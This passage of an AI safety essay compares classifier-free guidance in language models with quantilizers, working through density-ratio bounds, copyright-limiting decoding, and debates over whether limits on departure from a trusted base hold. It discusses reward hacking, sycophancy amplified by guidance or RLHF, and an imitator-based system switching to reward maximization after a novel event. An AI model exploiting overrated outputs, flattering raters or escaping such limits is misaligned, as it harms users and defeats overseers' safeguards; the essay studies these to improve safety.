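P(c|x) is a probability, so no positive power of it can exceed 1. The density ratio therefore cannot exceed 1/Z, and Z corresponds to the quantilizer's q. Like the quantilizer's bound, this one holds even if nobody knows which texts are harmful. If Z is 0.1 and ordinary sampling produces a harmful text once in a million attempts, the tilted distribution produces one at most once in 100,000.

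In the earlier example of ordinary texts, showy texts and parodies by experts, Z is 0.122 at γ = 5 and 0.0144 at γ = 20. The table shows how many times as likely each kind of text becomes. For comparison, it includes quantilizers that rank the texts by P(c|x) and have the same limits.

| Method | Limit | Ordinary | Showy | Parody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance, γ = 2 | 1.9 | 0.93 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
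| Guidance, γ = 5 | 8.2 | 0.51 | 5.4 | 8.2 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.122 | 8.2 | 0.20 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Guidance, γ = 20 | 70 | 0.0001 | 9.4 | 68 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.0144 | 70 | 0 | 9.4 | 70 |

This comparison of the two methods is valid because a theorem that Carey restates from Taylor gives every strategy an effective q, equal to one divided by its largest density ratio. For the tilted distribution, the effective q is Z or slightly more.

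### A hard cut and a smooth one

A quantilizer's designer picks q before the system sees any actions, and the limit of 1/q holds for every task and every goal. A user of guidance picks γ, but the limit depends on Z, which differs between prompts. At γ = 5, the limit is 8.2 for the expert texts, but for the letters in French, Z is 1 because every complete letter makes the requested language certain, so the tilted distribution equals the base.

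Z can also be very small, because P(c|x) is the probability of the exact prompt, not of its general meaning. Suppose nearly every reply makes the topic clear, but the probability of the prompt's exact wording given the reply is only one in a million. At γ = 2, Z is then about one in a million and the limit is about a million. Most replies have about the same P(c|x), so their probabilities hardly change. But a reply that quotes the prompt in full has a P(c|x) near 1. If one ordinary reply in a billion does this, about one in a thousand does under the tilted distribution.

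The two methods also favor different rare texts. A quantilizer multiplies the probability of every text above its cutoff by the same factor, so the highest-ranked texts gain no more than those just above the cutoff. Guidance has no cutoff, and its factor keeps rising with P(c|x). The parodies gain more than the showy texts at every scale above 1, and seven times as much at γ = 20. Unlike a quantilizer, guidance never removes the lower-ranked texts completely.

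For a given limit on the density ratio, a quantilizer achieves at least as much of its goal as any other method. In the expert example, it could match the average log P(c|x) that guidance reaches at γ = 5 with a limit of only 5.4 instead of 8.2. Guidance doesn't use its full limit because only the parodies come close to it. Guidance is the best method for keeping the KL divergence low, but a low KL divergence protects much less against rare harms than a limit on the density ratio does.

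### Negative prompts and second models

The bound of 1/Z depends on P(c|x) being a probability, and so at most 1. With a negative prompt c̄, the density ratio instead contains a power of p(x|c)/p(x|c̄), which has no upper bound.

Suppose one reply in a million contains a harmful suggestion, and that guidance at γ = 2 has little effect on the other replies. If the second run has an empty prompt and 1% of all texts come with the prompt c, then by Bayes' rule the suggestion is at most 100 times as likely with c as with the empty prompt, so guidance can raise its frequency to at most about one in 10,000. If the second run instead has a negative prompt with an instruction to be cautious, the suggestion might be a billion times less likely there than with c. Guidance would then give the suggestion a thousand times the combined weight of all the other replies, and it would appear in 99.9% of the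 output.

Subtracting a second model causes the same problem. A small model, or an earlier version of the same model, can give a text an arbitrarily small fraction of the probability that the first model gives it. This is why comparing a model with its earlier version can bring out behavior that the trained model shows only once in 100,000 replies.

### Predictions that break Bayes' rule

Even with an empty prompt, the ratio stays below 1/P(c) only if the unprompted prediction is a correctly weighted average of the model's predictions over all prompts. A language model can make both predictions without special training, but they aren't guaranteed to be consistent.

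The unprompted run predicts how a piece of text begins, while the prompted run predicts how a reply begins. Suppose 10% of all texts are replies to a certain kind of question, and 20% of those replies begin with "Yes". Bayes' rule requires at least 2% of all texts to begin with "Yes". But documents rarely begin that way, so a model with an empty context might give "Yes" a probability of 0.01%. The ratio of the prompted probability to the unprompted one is then 2,000, although Bayes' rule allows at most 10, and the implicit classifier gives the prompt a "probability" of 200. If the other openings have ratios near 1, guidance at γ = 2 makes nearly every reply begin with "Yes".

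Keeping the last token of the prompt in the second run, as Sanchez and colleagues did in their benchmark tests, would change the size of this mismatch but not necessarily eliminate it. The mismatch may be larger in models trained as assistants, because that training consists mostly of replies to prompts and includes little text written without one.

### Choosing one token at a time

Guidance in language models reweights tokens instead of whole texts, which can break the 1/Z limit even if every probability is exact. Suppose 1% of all texts come with the prompt, and that texts begin with *a* or *b* equally often with or without the prompt. After *b*, every text that comes with the prompt continues with a token found in no other texts. After *a*, only one in a million does so. At γ = 2, Z is about 0.505, so the tilted distribution can at most double the probability of any text. Token-by-token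 guidance still begins with *a* half the time, but after *a* it makes that token 100 times as likely.

The tilted distribution weights the rare text relative to all other texts, including the many after *b* that are equally strong evidence of the prompt. Guidance weights the revealing token relative only to the other tokens possible at that point, and nearly all of those give little evidence of the prompt.

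A weaker limit survives. The sum that guidance divides by at each token, Z(h), is never below 1 when γ is above 1, so the division can only lower a text's probability. The density ratio of a whole guided text is therefore at most (p(x|c)/p(x))^(γ−1). If Bayes' rule holds, this cannot exceed:

1 / P(c)^(γ−1)

This limit does not grow with the length of the text. For the cardiologist's byline, where P(c) is 0.0345, the limit is 29 at γ = 2 and 840 at γ = 3. For a long and specific prompt, the limit is far too high to be useful.

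If the two predictions break Bayes' rule, this limit fails too. A developer may still know a limit for each token, but these limits multiply. If guidance makes each token at most 1.05 times as likely, a text of 500 tokens could become 1.05^500, or about 4 × 10^10, times as likely. For any text that ordinary sampling produces more than about once in 40 billion attempts, that limit is above a probability of 1, so it rules nothing out. Few texts would gain the full 5% at every token, but a guarantee has to cover the worst case.

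Research on copyright shows how quickly per-token allowances add up. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) combines a "safe" model, trained only on openly licensed text, with a more capable "risky" one that may have memorized protected books. It uses the guidance formula with the safe model as the second prediction and a scale between 0 and 1. The user sets a budget for the KL divergence of the whole text from the safe model. At each token, the program finds the mixture closest to the risky model that the budget allows, and it carries any unused budget over to later tokens.

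The accounting is correct, but the guarantee can still provide no protection. Vijayavallabh (2026), in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, calculated what the guarantee allows for protected passages of 50 tokens. Given the preceding text, the median passage had a probability of about one in 10^69 under the safe model, or 160 nats of improbability (a nat is the unit of natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). At the developers' setting of 3 nats per token, a 200-token response has a budget of 600 nats, so a system could reproduce the passage every time without exceeding the budget. At 0.5 nats per token, the budget is 100 nats, and the guarantee still allows the passage in up to 63% of responses.

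These figures describe what the guarantee permits, which can be worse than what the system did. Vijayavallabh tested nine pairs of models and found that copying began only when the allowance per token reached 0.88 to 1.17 times the passage's average improbability per token, at which point the guarantee no longer excluded anything. Guidance could similarly behave well at scales where its worst-case limit is useless, but the evidence would have to come from tests, not the quantilizer's theorem.

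### The model as the base

All these limits compare guided text with the model's ordinary output, whereas the case for a quantilizer depends on a base that people trust. Vijayavallabh makes the same point about copyright. A system that picks among several drafts from a model trained on the web can satisfy a strict limit and still guarantee nothing, because the model itself may copy. In the experiments, picking among drafts multiplied the leaks from a contaminated base. The largest openly licensed model that passed the vetting was Comma-7B, which is far less capable than the leading models.

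If the base is the human distribution of text instead, the hidden cost may have no limit. Under Carey's version of the theorem, a system that sometimes takes an action to which the base gives zero probability can have an arbitrarily large hidden cost. A language model gives every token some probability, including tokens that nobody would write at that point. Even ordinary sampling therefore lacks a strict guarantee relative to human text, and guidance can make those tokens more likely.

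### What a plausibility constraint restores

The plausibility constraint keeps only tokens whose ordinary probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. With the usual fraction of 0.1 and a top token at 0.5, each remaining token has an ordinary probability of at least 0.05. Its guided probability cannot exceed 1, so guidance makes it at most 20 times as likely. This limit holds for any guidance scale, negative prompt or second model. If the top token has a probability of only 0.02, the minimum is 0.002 and guidance can make a token up to 500 times as likely.

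In the example with the cautious negative prompt, the constraint would block the harmful suggestion if it depended on a single token with a probability of one in a million. But a sequence of ten tokens with a probability of 0.25 each is about as unlikely, and each token is plausible enough to pass. Guidance could raise each token's probability nearly fourfold, making the whole sequence nearly certain.

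A limit on whole texts doesn't imply a limit on single tokens either. In Vijayavallabh's example, a program draws two drafts and picks one, so no complete output becomes more than twice as likely. Yet after a rare first token, a particular second token becomes about 1,000 times as likely as under the base model. The program picks a draft with that first token and the other continuation only when both drafts have them. This makes the first token about 500 times rarer, and when it does appear, the favored continuation nearly always follows. A developer who wants protection both for the whole document and at each step would need both kinds of limit.

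### Setting the guidance scale from q

In the best case, a developer could choose q first and derive γ from it. Z is 1 at γ = 1 and falls as γ rises, so the developer can increase γ until Z equals q. For the expert texts, q = 0.1 corresponds to a scale of about 5.6. To estimate Z for a real prompt, a program would draw many texts with the prompt, compute the probability of each with and without the prompt, and multiply the ratio by P(c) to get P(c|x). It would have to repeat this for every new prompt. The result would also apply only to exact samples from the tilted distribution, which token-by-token guidance does not produce.

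Anchored decoding suggests a more practical method, which is to fix the limit and let the scale vary. He, Hayase and colleagues usually limit KL divergence, but they show that their guarantee also works with the largest density ratio. For guidance, the accounting could go as follows:

1. The program starts with an allowance of 1/q for the whole text.
2. At each token, it uses the largest scale, up to the one the user asked for, at which no token's density ratio exceeds the remaining allowance.
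3. It draws a token and divides the allowance by that token's density ratio.
4. If the allowance falls to 1, it returns to ordinary sampling.

No finished text can then be more than 1/q times as likely as it is under ordinary sampling. The guarantee doesn't depend on Bayes' rule or the tilted distribution, and it holds with a negative prompt, because the program measures each ratio directly.

Keeping the quantilizer's bound leaves little room for guidance in a long text. With q = 0.01, an allowance spread evenly over 500 tokens lets each token become only 0.9% more likely. In the earlier four-token example, that would permit a scale of about 1.002. The program could instead use the allowance at a few important points, but a theorem by Vijayavallabh limits their number. With q = 0.01, the predictions can differ from ordinary sampling by more than 0.1 nats at no more than 46 tokens on average,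 however long the text is. Methods that guide only uncertain tokens would suit this approach, but MTI guided 15% to 33% of tokens, which is hundreds in a long chain of reasoning.

A developer could also construct a second prediction for which Bayes' rule has to hold, by listing eight prompts, including c, and replacing p(x) with the average of the eight resulting probabilities for a whole text. That average is always at least one-eighth of p(x|c). By the argument that gave the weaker limit, token-by-token guidance then makes no text more than 8^(γ−1) times as likely, whatever its length. For q = 0.01, γ could be as high as 3.2. Each token would need eight passes through the model, and guidance would fade once the text showed which of the eight prompts it came from. This follows from the formulas, but only experiments could show whether it would improve the text.

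The simplest way to keep a chosen limit is to leave the token probabilities unchanged and select among complete drafts. If a program draws n drafts from the prompted model and picks one by any rule, no text becomes more than n times as likely. With 64 drafts, the chance of reproducing the median protected passage at the start of a response stays below one in 10^67. The program could pick the draft with the highest p(x|c)/p(x), which would favor the same texts as guidance does.

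Vijayavallabh compared picking among drafts with anchored decoding at 0.5 nats per token, using language models as judges. In the main test, picking among drafts reliably improved on a single draft from the safe model, and anchored decoding made no meaningful difference. But drawing the drafts took about 22 times as much computation as anchored decoding when the server ran only the safe model, and with equal computation anchored decoding did better. Picking more often also weakens the limit. Choosing among 64 continuations after every 10 tokens raises it to 64^20, or about 10^36, for a 200-token text. For ten replies in one conversation, each chosen from 64 drafts, the combined limit is about 10^18.

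Whichever method sets the limit, a developer also has to know how often the base causes harm. If N ordinary samples from the base contain no harmful text, the probability of such text is at most 3/N with 95% confidence. To show that a harm stays below one in 10,000 under a limit of 8.2, a tester would need about 246,000 harm-free samples. The result would apply only to the prompts tested and the harms that the tester can recognize. The developer has to assume that the base seldom causes harms nobody has thought of. People's record on a task can support that assumption, but the developer needs separate evidence that a language model is as safe as the people it imitates.

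## What guidance shows about the case for quantilization

A developer who meets all these conditions has a system at most 1/q times as harmful as its base. Meeting the conditions is worthwhile only if the system can also do something useful that the base can't. Critics and defenders of quantilizers disagree about whether it can.

### The dispute over quantilizers and generative models

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn starts with a model prompted to write as a good person who wants to accomplish some task. A single sample from this model is about as safe as a random good person's plan, and no more capable. It is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve quantum chemistry, because both are rare under the base distribution.

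The developer could prompt for a good and extremely capable person instead. That would bring top human performance, along with the risks that capable people create, such as the risk that a biologist's invention inadvertently makes engineered pandemics more likely. Drawing many plans and keeping the best might select the work of a biologist more able than any now alive, or of a deceptive AI posing as one. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful.

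Jermyn also thinks that quantilization takes too much computation. Finding a plan in the top fraction q takes about 1/q drafts and provides log₂(1/q) bits of selection, so a thousand drafts provide about 10 bits and a million only 20. He expects that training a larger model for longer would be a better use of the computation.

Guidance applies pressure in a similar direction for the price of one extra pass per token. Suppose the prompt asks for a good and extremely capable person, and the negative prompt asks only for a good person. The target distribution is then proportional to:

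p(x|good) · P(capable|x, good)^γ

Guidance counts the evidence of capability γ times and the evidence of goodness only once. Raising γ would give a developer more of whatever signals capability, with no extra assurance about anything else and no limit chosen in advance.

A reader replied to Jermyn that quantilizers don't need to be safer than generative models, only safer than systems that aren't generative models, such as maximizers. In the earlier stock-market example, the quantilizer causes a crash ten times as often as people do but a hundred times less often than the maximizer. Jermyn and the reader can both be right, because whether the quantilizer looks good or bad depends on whether the developer would otherwise have built a maximizer or used the plain model.

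Another reader objected that the guarantee disappears unless the hidden cost of each action has an upper limit, and the reply expressed doubt that any useful limit exists. The proof needs only Carey's slightly weaker assumption, a limit on the average hidden cost under the base distribution, but nobody can measure the cost of disasters that have never happened. Quantilization still limits how much more likely a disaster can become, however severe it is.

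Some critics consider a quantilizer to be only an optimizer with few bits of choice. Consider a perfect optimizer that has to describe its strategy in n bits. Up to a constant number of bits, it achieves its goal about as well as a quantilizer with q = 2^−n, for two reasons:

- The optimizer can match the quantilizer. In a fixed pseudorandom list of strategies, one of the first few times 2^n entries almost certainly belongs to the top fraction 2^−n. Giving that entry's position takes about n bits.
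- The quantilizer can match the optimizer if the base favors strategies with short descriptions. The best n-bit strategy then has roughly 2^−n of the base's probability, so everything in a top fraction of that size does at least as well.

A quantilizer can be safer than an optimizer with limited output, because the equivalence between them concerns how well each achieves its goal, not how much harm it does. An optimizer limited to 3 bits of output can name any of the five stock-market actions, and it rigs the market every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 applies about 3.3 bits of selection but rigs the market only 1% of the time, because people rarely do it. This safety comes from the base distribution, and a base that favored short descriptions over human habits would provide little safety.

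The dispute also covers reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to earn high ratings from people or from a model of their judgments. A developer could instead train a model on texts labeled with their ratings, then prompt it for a high rating that people's texts regularly get. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers get a rating of 8, and two of those 100 flatter the rater. Another five answers get a 10, and four of those five flatter the rater. A model prompted for an 8 would then flatter the rater 2% of the time, while a model that reproduced the top-rated answers would do so 80% of the time.

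The milder method tends to perform worse, and its advantage shrinks as the requested rating becomes more extreme. Guidance can shrink that advantage further. If a flattering answer has a 40% chance of getting a 10 and an honest one has a 1% chance, prompting for a 10 multiplies the odds of flattery by 40, and guidance at γ = 2 raises that multiplier to 1,600.

One proposal in the comments on Jermyn's post would let the base improve gradually. The model would keep learning from its own outputs and their rewards, and the developer would keep requesting a reward in the top 5% of those seen so far. Jermyn did not find this very comforting, since a continuous path could lead from an ordinary human to a dangerous model. The arithmetic supports his concern because the increases multiply across rounds. If each round replaced the base with its own top 5%, five rounds could make an output 20^5, or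 3.2 million, times as likely as at the start, although no round exceeded a factor of 20. Training a model to reproduce its own guided predictions also changes the base.

### The argument that guidance undercuts quantilization

None of these writers discusses guidance, and no published work appears to connect it with quantilization directly. The three arguments that follow are therefore assembled here from two literatures, one on controlling generative models and the other on limiting optimization. The argument against quantilization has three premises and a conclusion:

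1. A quantilizer's guarantee is reassuring only near a human distribution that people trust.
2. Guidance with γ above 1 moves a model's output away from that distribution.
3. Developers use guidance because it improves the output.
4. So developers will leave the trusted distribution when it pays, and the guarantee will not protect anyone.

The guarantee weakens gradually as the model moves away from the base distribution. A system that is at most three times as likely as people to cause some harm may still be acceptable if people rarely cause it. The argument therefore depends on how far guidance moves the model at the scales developers would choose.

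Qi and colleagues describe a scale above 1 as extrapolating beyond the standard policy, but a small scale may not extrapolate far. If the model's predictions obey Bayes' rule and 1% of all texts come with the prompt, guidance makes no text more than 1.6 times as likely at γ = 1.1, or 10 times at γ = 1.5. If only one text in a million comes with the prompt, the limits rise to 4 times and 1,000 times. So the same small scale can be almost harmless with a common prompt but lose most of its guarantee with a specific one. These limits are worst cases, and most texts would change much less.

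A modest guidance scale can also bring a model's output closer to human writing if the model gives an instruction less weight than people would. The choice of base distribution matters too, because ordinary prompting already departs from human writing as a whole. Carey called quantilization's guarantee weak for that reason in *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021).

The claim about developers is harder to defend, because few of them use guidance for text. *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* reports that models that answer questions about images are usually run without guidance, because it does not reliably improve their performance. Guidance is standard in text-to-image systems, but their users do not give up a guarantee like the quantilizer's by using it.

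Post-training is better evidence than guidance that developers will leave the human distribution when doing so is useful. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues described all leading language models as products of reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from a purely predictive base model. The penalty keeps some connection to the base model, but *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* notes that DAPO, a popular training method for reasoning models, removes it.

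Guidance shows how developers could be tempted to push an adjustable setting too far. Frans and colleagues count it as an advantage that a user can change the scale after training, while most competing methods need a new training run for each setting. A developer can therefore always try a slightly higher scale. Each increase may do little damage, and the developer may discover the harmful level only after passing it. The fraction q in a quantilizer is just as easy to change, so people need some reason from outside the design to leave it alone.

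Even strong incentives to abandon a limit would not refute the guarantee. If developers drop the limit to improve their products, it has a drawback, but it could still work for those who keep it. Someone choosing a guidance scale for French translation also has less to lose than someone choosing q for an agent that could cause a disaster. The first argument is therefore a reasonable warning about adoption but a weak objection to the design, and guidance is not the best evidence for it.

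### Staying close to an imitator

A more serious threat to the reassurance applies even without guidance. Keeping a system close to a model of trusted people may not keep it close to the people themselves. Cohen and colleagues study this problem for systems that pursue a reward under a limit on KL divergence, and they call quantilization a closely related approach.

They begin with a simple case in which a trusted person never takes a certain action, while a model of that person takes it once in a thousand decisions. The model is a good imitation by the usual measure, which averages over what the person does. A system that copies the model exactly has zero KL divergence from the model but infinite KL divergence from the person, because it sometimes does what the person never does.

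Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable explanation of the trusted people's behavior and gives more weight to shorter ones. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Something simple happens for the first time, such as the system being about to send an email to the White House.
2. The imitator has seen how people behaved before this event, but not after it.
3. For each explanation of the past behavior, there is a slightly longer one in which people behave the same way until the event and then maximize the reward.
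4. The past data fit both explanations equally well, so the imitator cannot rule out the longer one. It gives that explanation a share of at least 2^−Δ relative to the original, where Δ is the extra length in bits.
5. A reward-seeking system can adopt the maximizing behavior at a KL divergence of about Δ bits.

Δ depends on how simple the reward and the event are, not on how safe the people were. If Δ is 30 bits, a limit of 31 bits over the system's lifetime allows the system to maximize the reward after the event. Over a million tokens, that limit averages about 0.00003 bits per token. More data helps very slowly, because the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, as Cohen and colleagues prove.

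This also supplies the missing assumption in the argument about optimizers with few bits of choice. In new situations, an ideal imitator favors strategies with short descriptions, even though people may not. A quantilizer with q below 2^−30, about one in a billion, could then behave as a maximizer. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 is much better protected. If the imitator gives the maximizing behavior a probability of one in a billion, this quantilizer adopts it with a probability of at most one in ten million per lifetime, provided it treats the whole lifetime as a single choice.

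Because real language models are not ideal Bayesian imitators, Cohen and colleagues trained the open model Mixtral-8x7B with reinforcement learning and a KL penalty. They found that the base model tended not to give simple behaviors very low probability, and that the trained system exploited this. They call the results bad but not catastrophic. The experiment does not settle whether behavior that nearly maximizes a reward is simple in practice, as the theory requires.

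They propose replacing the base with an imitator that asks a person for help when it is uncertain. In theory, this avoids giving weight to behavior that the imitator merely can't rule out. But the imitator requires an impossible amount of computation, and nobody has tested an approximation for this purpose. Until someone tests one, the assumption that the base is trustworthy is a bigger weakness in the case for quantilization than anything guidance has shown.

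### The argument that departures limit themselves

A defender of quantilization can draw the opposite conclusion from the experiments. Its premises are:

1. Guidance helps most at small scales.
2. Higher scales produce repetitive, incoherent or incorrect text.
3. Developers notice such text and have no use for it.

On this view, anyone who moves too far from human writing soon has a reason to move back. A quantilizer would lose little by staying near its base distribution, because there is little to gain farther away.

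There is good evidence for using small guidance scales in code, translation and reasoning, although style matching tolerated higher ones. It is less clear that the failures at high scales happened because the text was far from human writing. Token-by-token guidance does not sample exactly from the intended distribution, and it magnifies errors in tiny probabilities. Sampling exactly from the tilted distribution at a high scale, with an accurate model, would produce texts that the prompted model sometimes writes anyway. In the earlier example of experts' texts, these would be fluent parodies. The broken text may therefore come from the crude extrapolation rather than from a limit that would also apply to a better method.

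Many of the first tests also used weak models, whose probabilities contain more errors. But a stronger model can't necessarily take more guidance. In the tests of reasoning models, guidance at every token helped the weakest model most and made the strongest one worse. The strongest model had less room to improve, so the result doesn't establish how much guidance a stronger model can take before its text breaks down.

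Improved methods may move the breaking point. *Commitment Before Realization* (Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys, 2026) studied LLaDA-Instruct, a masked diffusion model, on 13 kinds of tasks with checkable requirements, using 200 prompts for each. Its main setting corresponded to γ = 3. Every kind of task included some prompts that succeeded without guidance, some that needed it, some that it harmed and some that failed either way.

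They then turned guidance off between 5% and 60% of the way through and let the model finish by ordinary sampling. Where guidance helped, the benefit often came early. For prompts with a safe stopping point before the end, stopping there preserved the success rate, within a margin set in advance, on all 13 kinds of tasks, even though many tokens were still blank. Strong guidance could make the text less fluent, though moderate guidance could make it more fluent. A developer who guides only the early part of generation might therefore get the benefit of a high scale with less of the damage. But Zhou and colleagues did not test how high the scale could then go, and a masked model can settle the outline of a text early in a way that an ordinary language model can't.

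The kind of damage also varies between models. *Projected Autoregression* (2026) describes a language model that plans several future tokens at once, refining points in a continuous space before converting them to tokens. Guidance scales from 1.5 to 3 gave the best results. Higher scales made the planned tokens more coherent but less diverse. A developer who checks individual outputs would not see this loss of diversity as broken text.

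Other ways of departing from the base distribution may produce no visible failure. If a program draws many complete drafts and picks the one that a reward model rates highest, each draft is an ordinary sample, so choosing from more drafts does not garble the sentences. But *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) points out that this method is vulnerable to reward hacking if the reward model is accurate only on typical responses, so the selected draft can be fluent and highly rated but still bad. The paper proposes lowering the ratings of responses about which the reward model is uncertain.

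*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) describes the same weakness in training. A judge can agree with the true reward on typical outputs and still overrate a few rare ones, which training then makes common. In tests on clinical notes and on sycophancy, the model's ordinary outputs showed little sign of the problem. Correcting the judge with labels on the model's current outputs did not fix it, but labels on samples chosen to reach the overrated outputs reduced it.

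Cohen and colleagues also discuss an experiment by Gao and colleagues, who optimized a simple proxy for a more complicated "real" reward. The two rewards were very similar on the base model's outputs. As optimization increased, the real reward rose and then fell, roughly following a parabola. This supports the idea that optimization helps only up to a point, but a developer who could see only the proxy would not know where that point was.

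The most serious gap is that none of the guidance experiments on language models described above tested for output that was both competent and harmful. They measured accuracy, style, fluency, adherence to instructions and, in a few cases, resistance to attacks. Text can stay fluent while a harmful suggestion becomes far more common.

A direct test could ask a model for programs and check each one for working code and for security flaws that the usual tests miss. Suppose the results were:

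| γ | Programs that work | Working programs with a hidden flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 66% | 4% |
| 3 | 20% | 10% |

A developer with these invented results would choose γ = 1.5 for its accuracy and avoid γ = 3 because so many programs fail. The failures at γ = 3 would not prevent the fourfold increase in hidden flaws at γ = 1.5. Real results might show no increase, or even a decrease, but the published experiments can't distinguish these possibilities.

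The argument would also require measuring departure from the human distribution by density ratio instead of guidance scale. If researchers found that performance peaked at a maximum density ratio of 2 or 3, a quantilizer with q between a third and a half could allow a departure of that size. Current evidence shows that high guidance scales often fail, but it doesn't show that results are best at the human distribution, and the low-temperature chess models are a counterexample to that claim.

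### The argument that guidance is beside the point

Guidance may not be evidence for or against quantilization. Taylor designed quantilizers to restrain a system that pursues a goal, whereas guidance makes a model follow its prompt. If someone asks for a letter in French, a higher guidance scale makes the letter more recognizably French. The model doesn't choose an outcome in the world and search for ways to bring it about. On this view, we can learn very little about quantilizers from a failure of guidance.

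The separation is less clear than it looks, because the tilted distribution solves an optimization problem whose goal is following the prompt. But pursuing that goal need not be dangerous, and a model whose output makes the prompt too obvious may only be tedious to read. The objection is stronger when the prompt describes success.

*Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* provides a clear example. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues needed a negative prompt for models that answer questions about images. An empty prompt was unsuitable because models trained on instructions always expect one. They found that it worked best to repeat the question and add an instruction to give a wrong answer. If the ordinary prompt produces answers as though the model had been asked for correct ones, Bayes' rule gives:

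p(y|x) / p(y|x⁻) = constant × P(correct|x, y) / P(incorrect|x, y)

Here x is the question, x⁻ is the question with the added instruction, and y is the answer. The constant does not depend on the answer, so the ratio measures how likely an answer is to be correct, according to the model. Li and colleagues used the difference between the two predictions to decide which tokens to emphasize in training, not to guide sampling. But guidance with this pair of prompts would favor answers that the model rates as likely to be correct.

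Suppose the model assigns one answer a 90% chance of being correct (odds of 9 to 1) and another a 99% chance (99 to 1). At γ = 3, guidance on the whole answer multiplies their probabilities by the squares of these odds, so the second answer's multiplier is 121 times the first's. This is useful if the model's estimates are accurate. But if the second answer is wrong and the model overrates it, guidance selects the mistake for the same reason that a reward-seeking system exploits an overrated output.

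The experiments on robots and molecules also show that guidance can steer outputs toward higher rewards. A defender of the third argument could answer that these systems were specially trained on labels, goals or properties, while an ordinary language model learns only which texts tend to go with which prompts. Asked for a successful business plan, it may produce text that resembles accounts of success, whether or not the plan would work.

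Zhou and colleagues make this distinction exact for a single step. Let δ be the amount by which the prompt raises each candidate's logit, and let s be the chance that the finished text will meet the requirement if the model continues from that candidate without guidance. For a scale slightly above 1, the change in the chance of success is approximately:

(γ − 1) × the covariance of δ and s

Covariance is positive if the tokens the prompt favors tend to lead to success. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% and δ values of 0, 1 and 2. If they lead to success 20%, 50% and 80% of the time, the covariance is about 0.18. Guiding this one choice at γ = 1.1 raises the chance of success from 41% to 43%. If the success rates are in the reverse order, the same guidance lowers it from 59% to 57%.

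Guidance therefore favors success only to the extent that following the prompt tends to coincide with succeeding. A quantilizer ranks actions directly by its goal, so selecting the top fraction can't lower its average score on that goal. The third argument, that guidance doesn't test what happens when a system pursues a goal beyond the human range, largely holds for a prompt such as "write in French". The two methods have more in common when the prompt asks for correct answers or high rewards.

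The quantilizer's safety guarantee, however, doesn't depend on why an output became more likely. It limits the probability of every action because nobody knows which ones would do hidden harm. If a request for French makes some dangerous sentence a thousand times as likely, the danger from that sentence rises a thousandfold, even though the request was only for French. Guidance can therefore be a fair test of what happens to rare outputs when a developer changes a trusted distribution without a cap, even if we learn little from it about the benefits of pursuing a goal.
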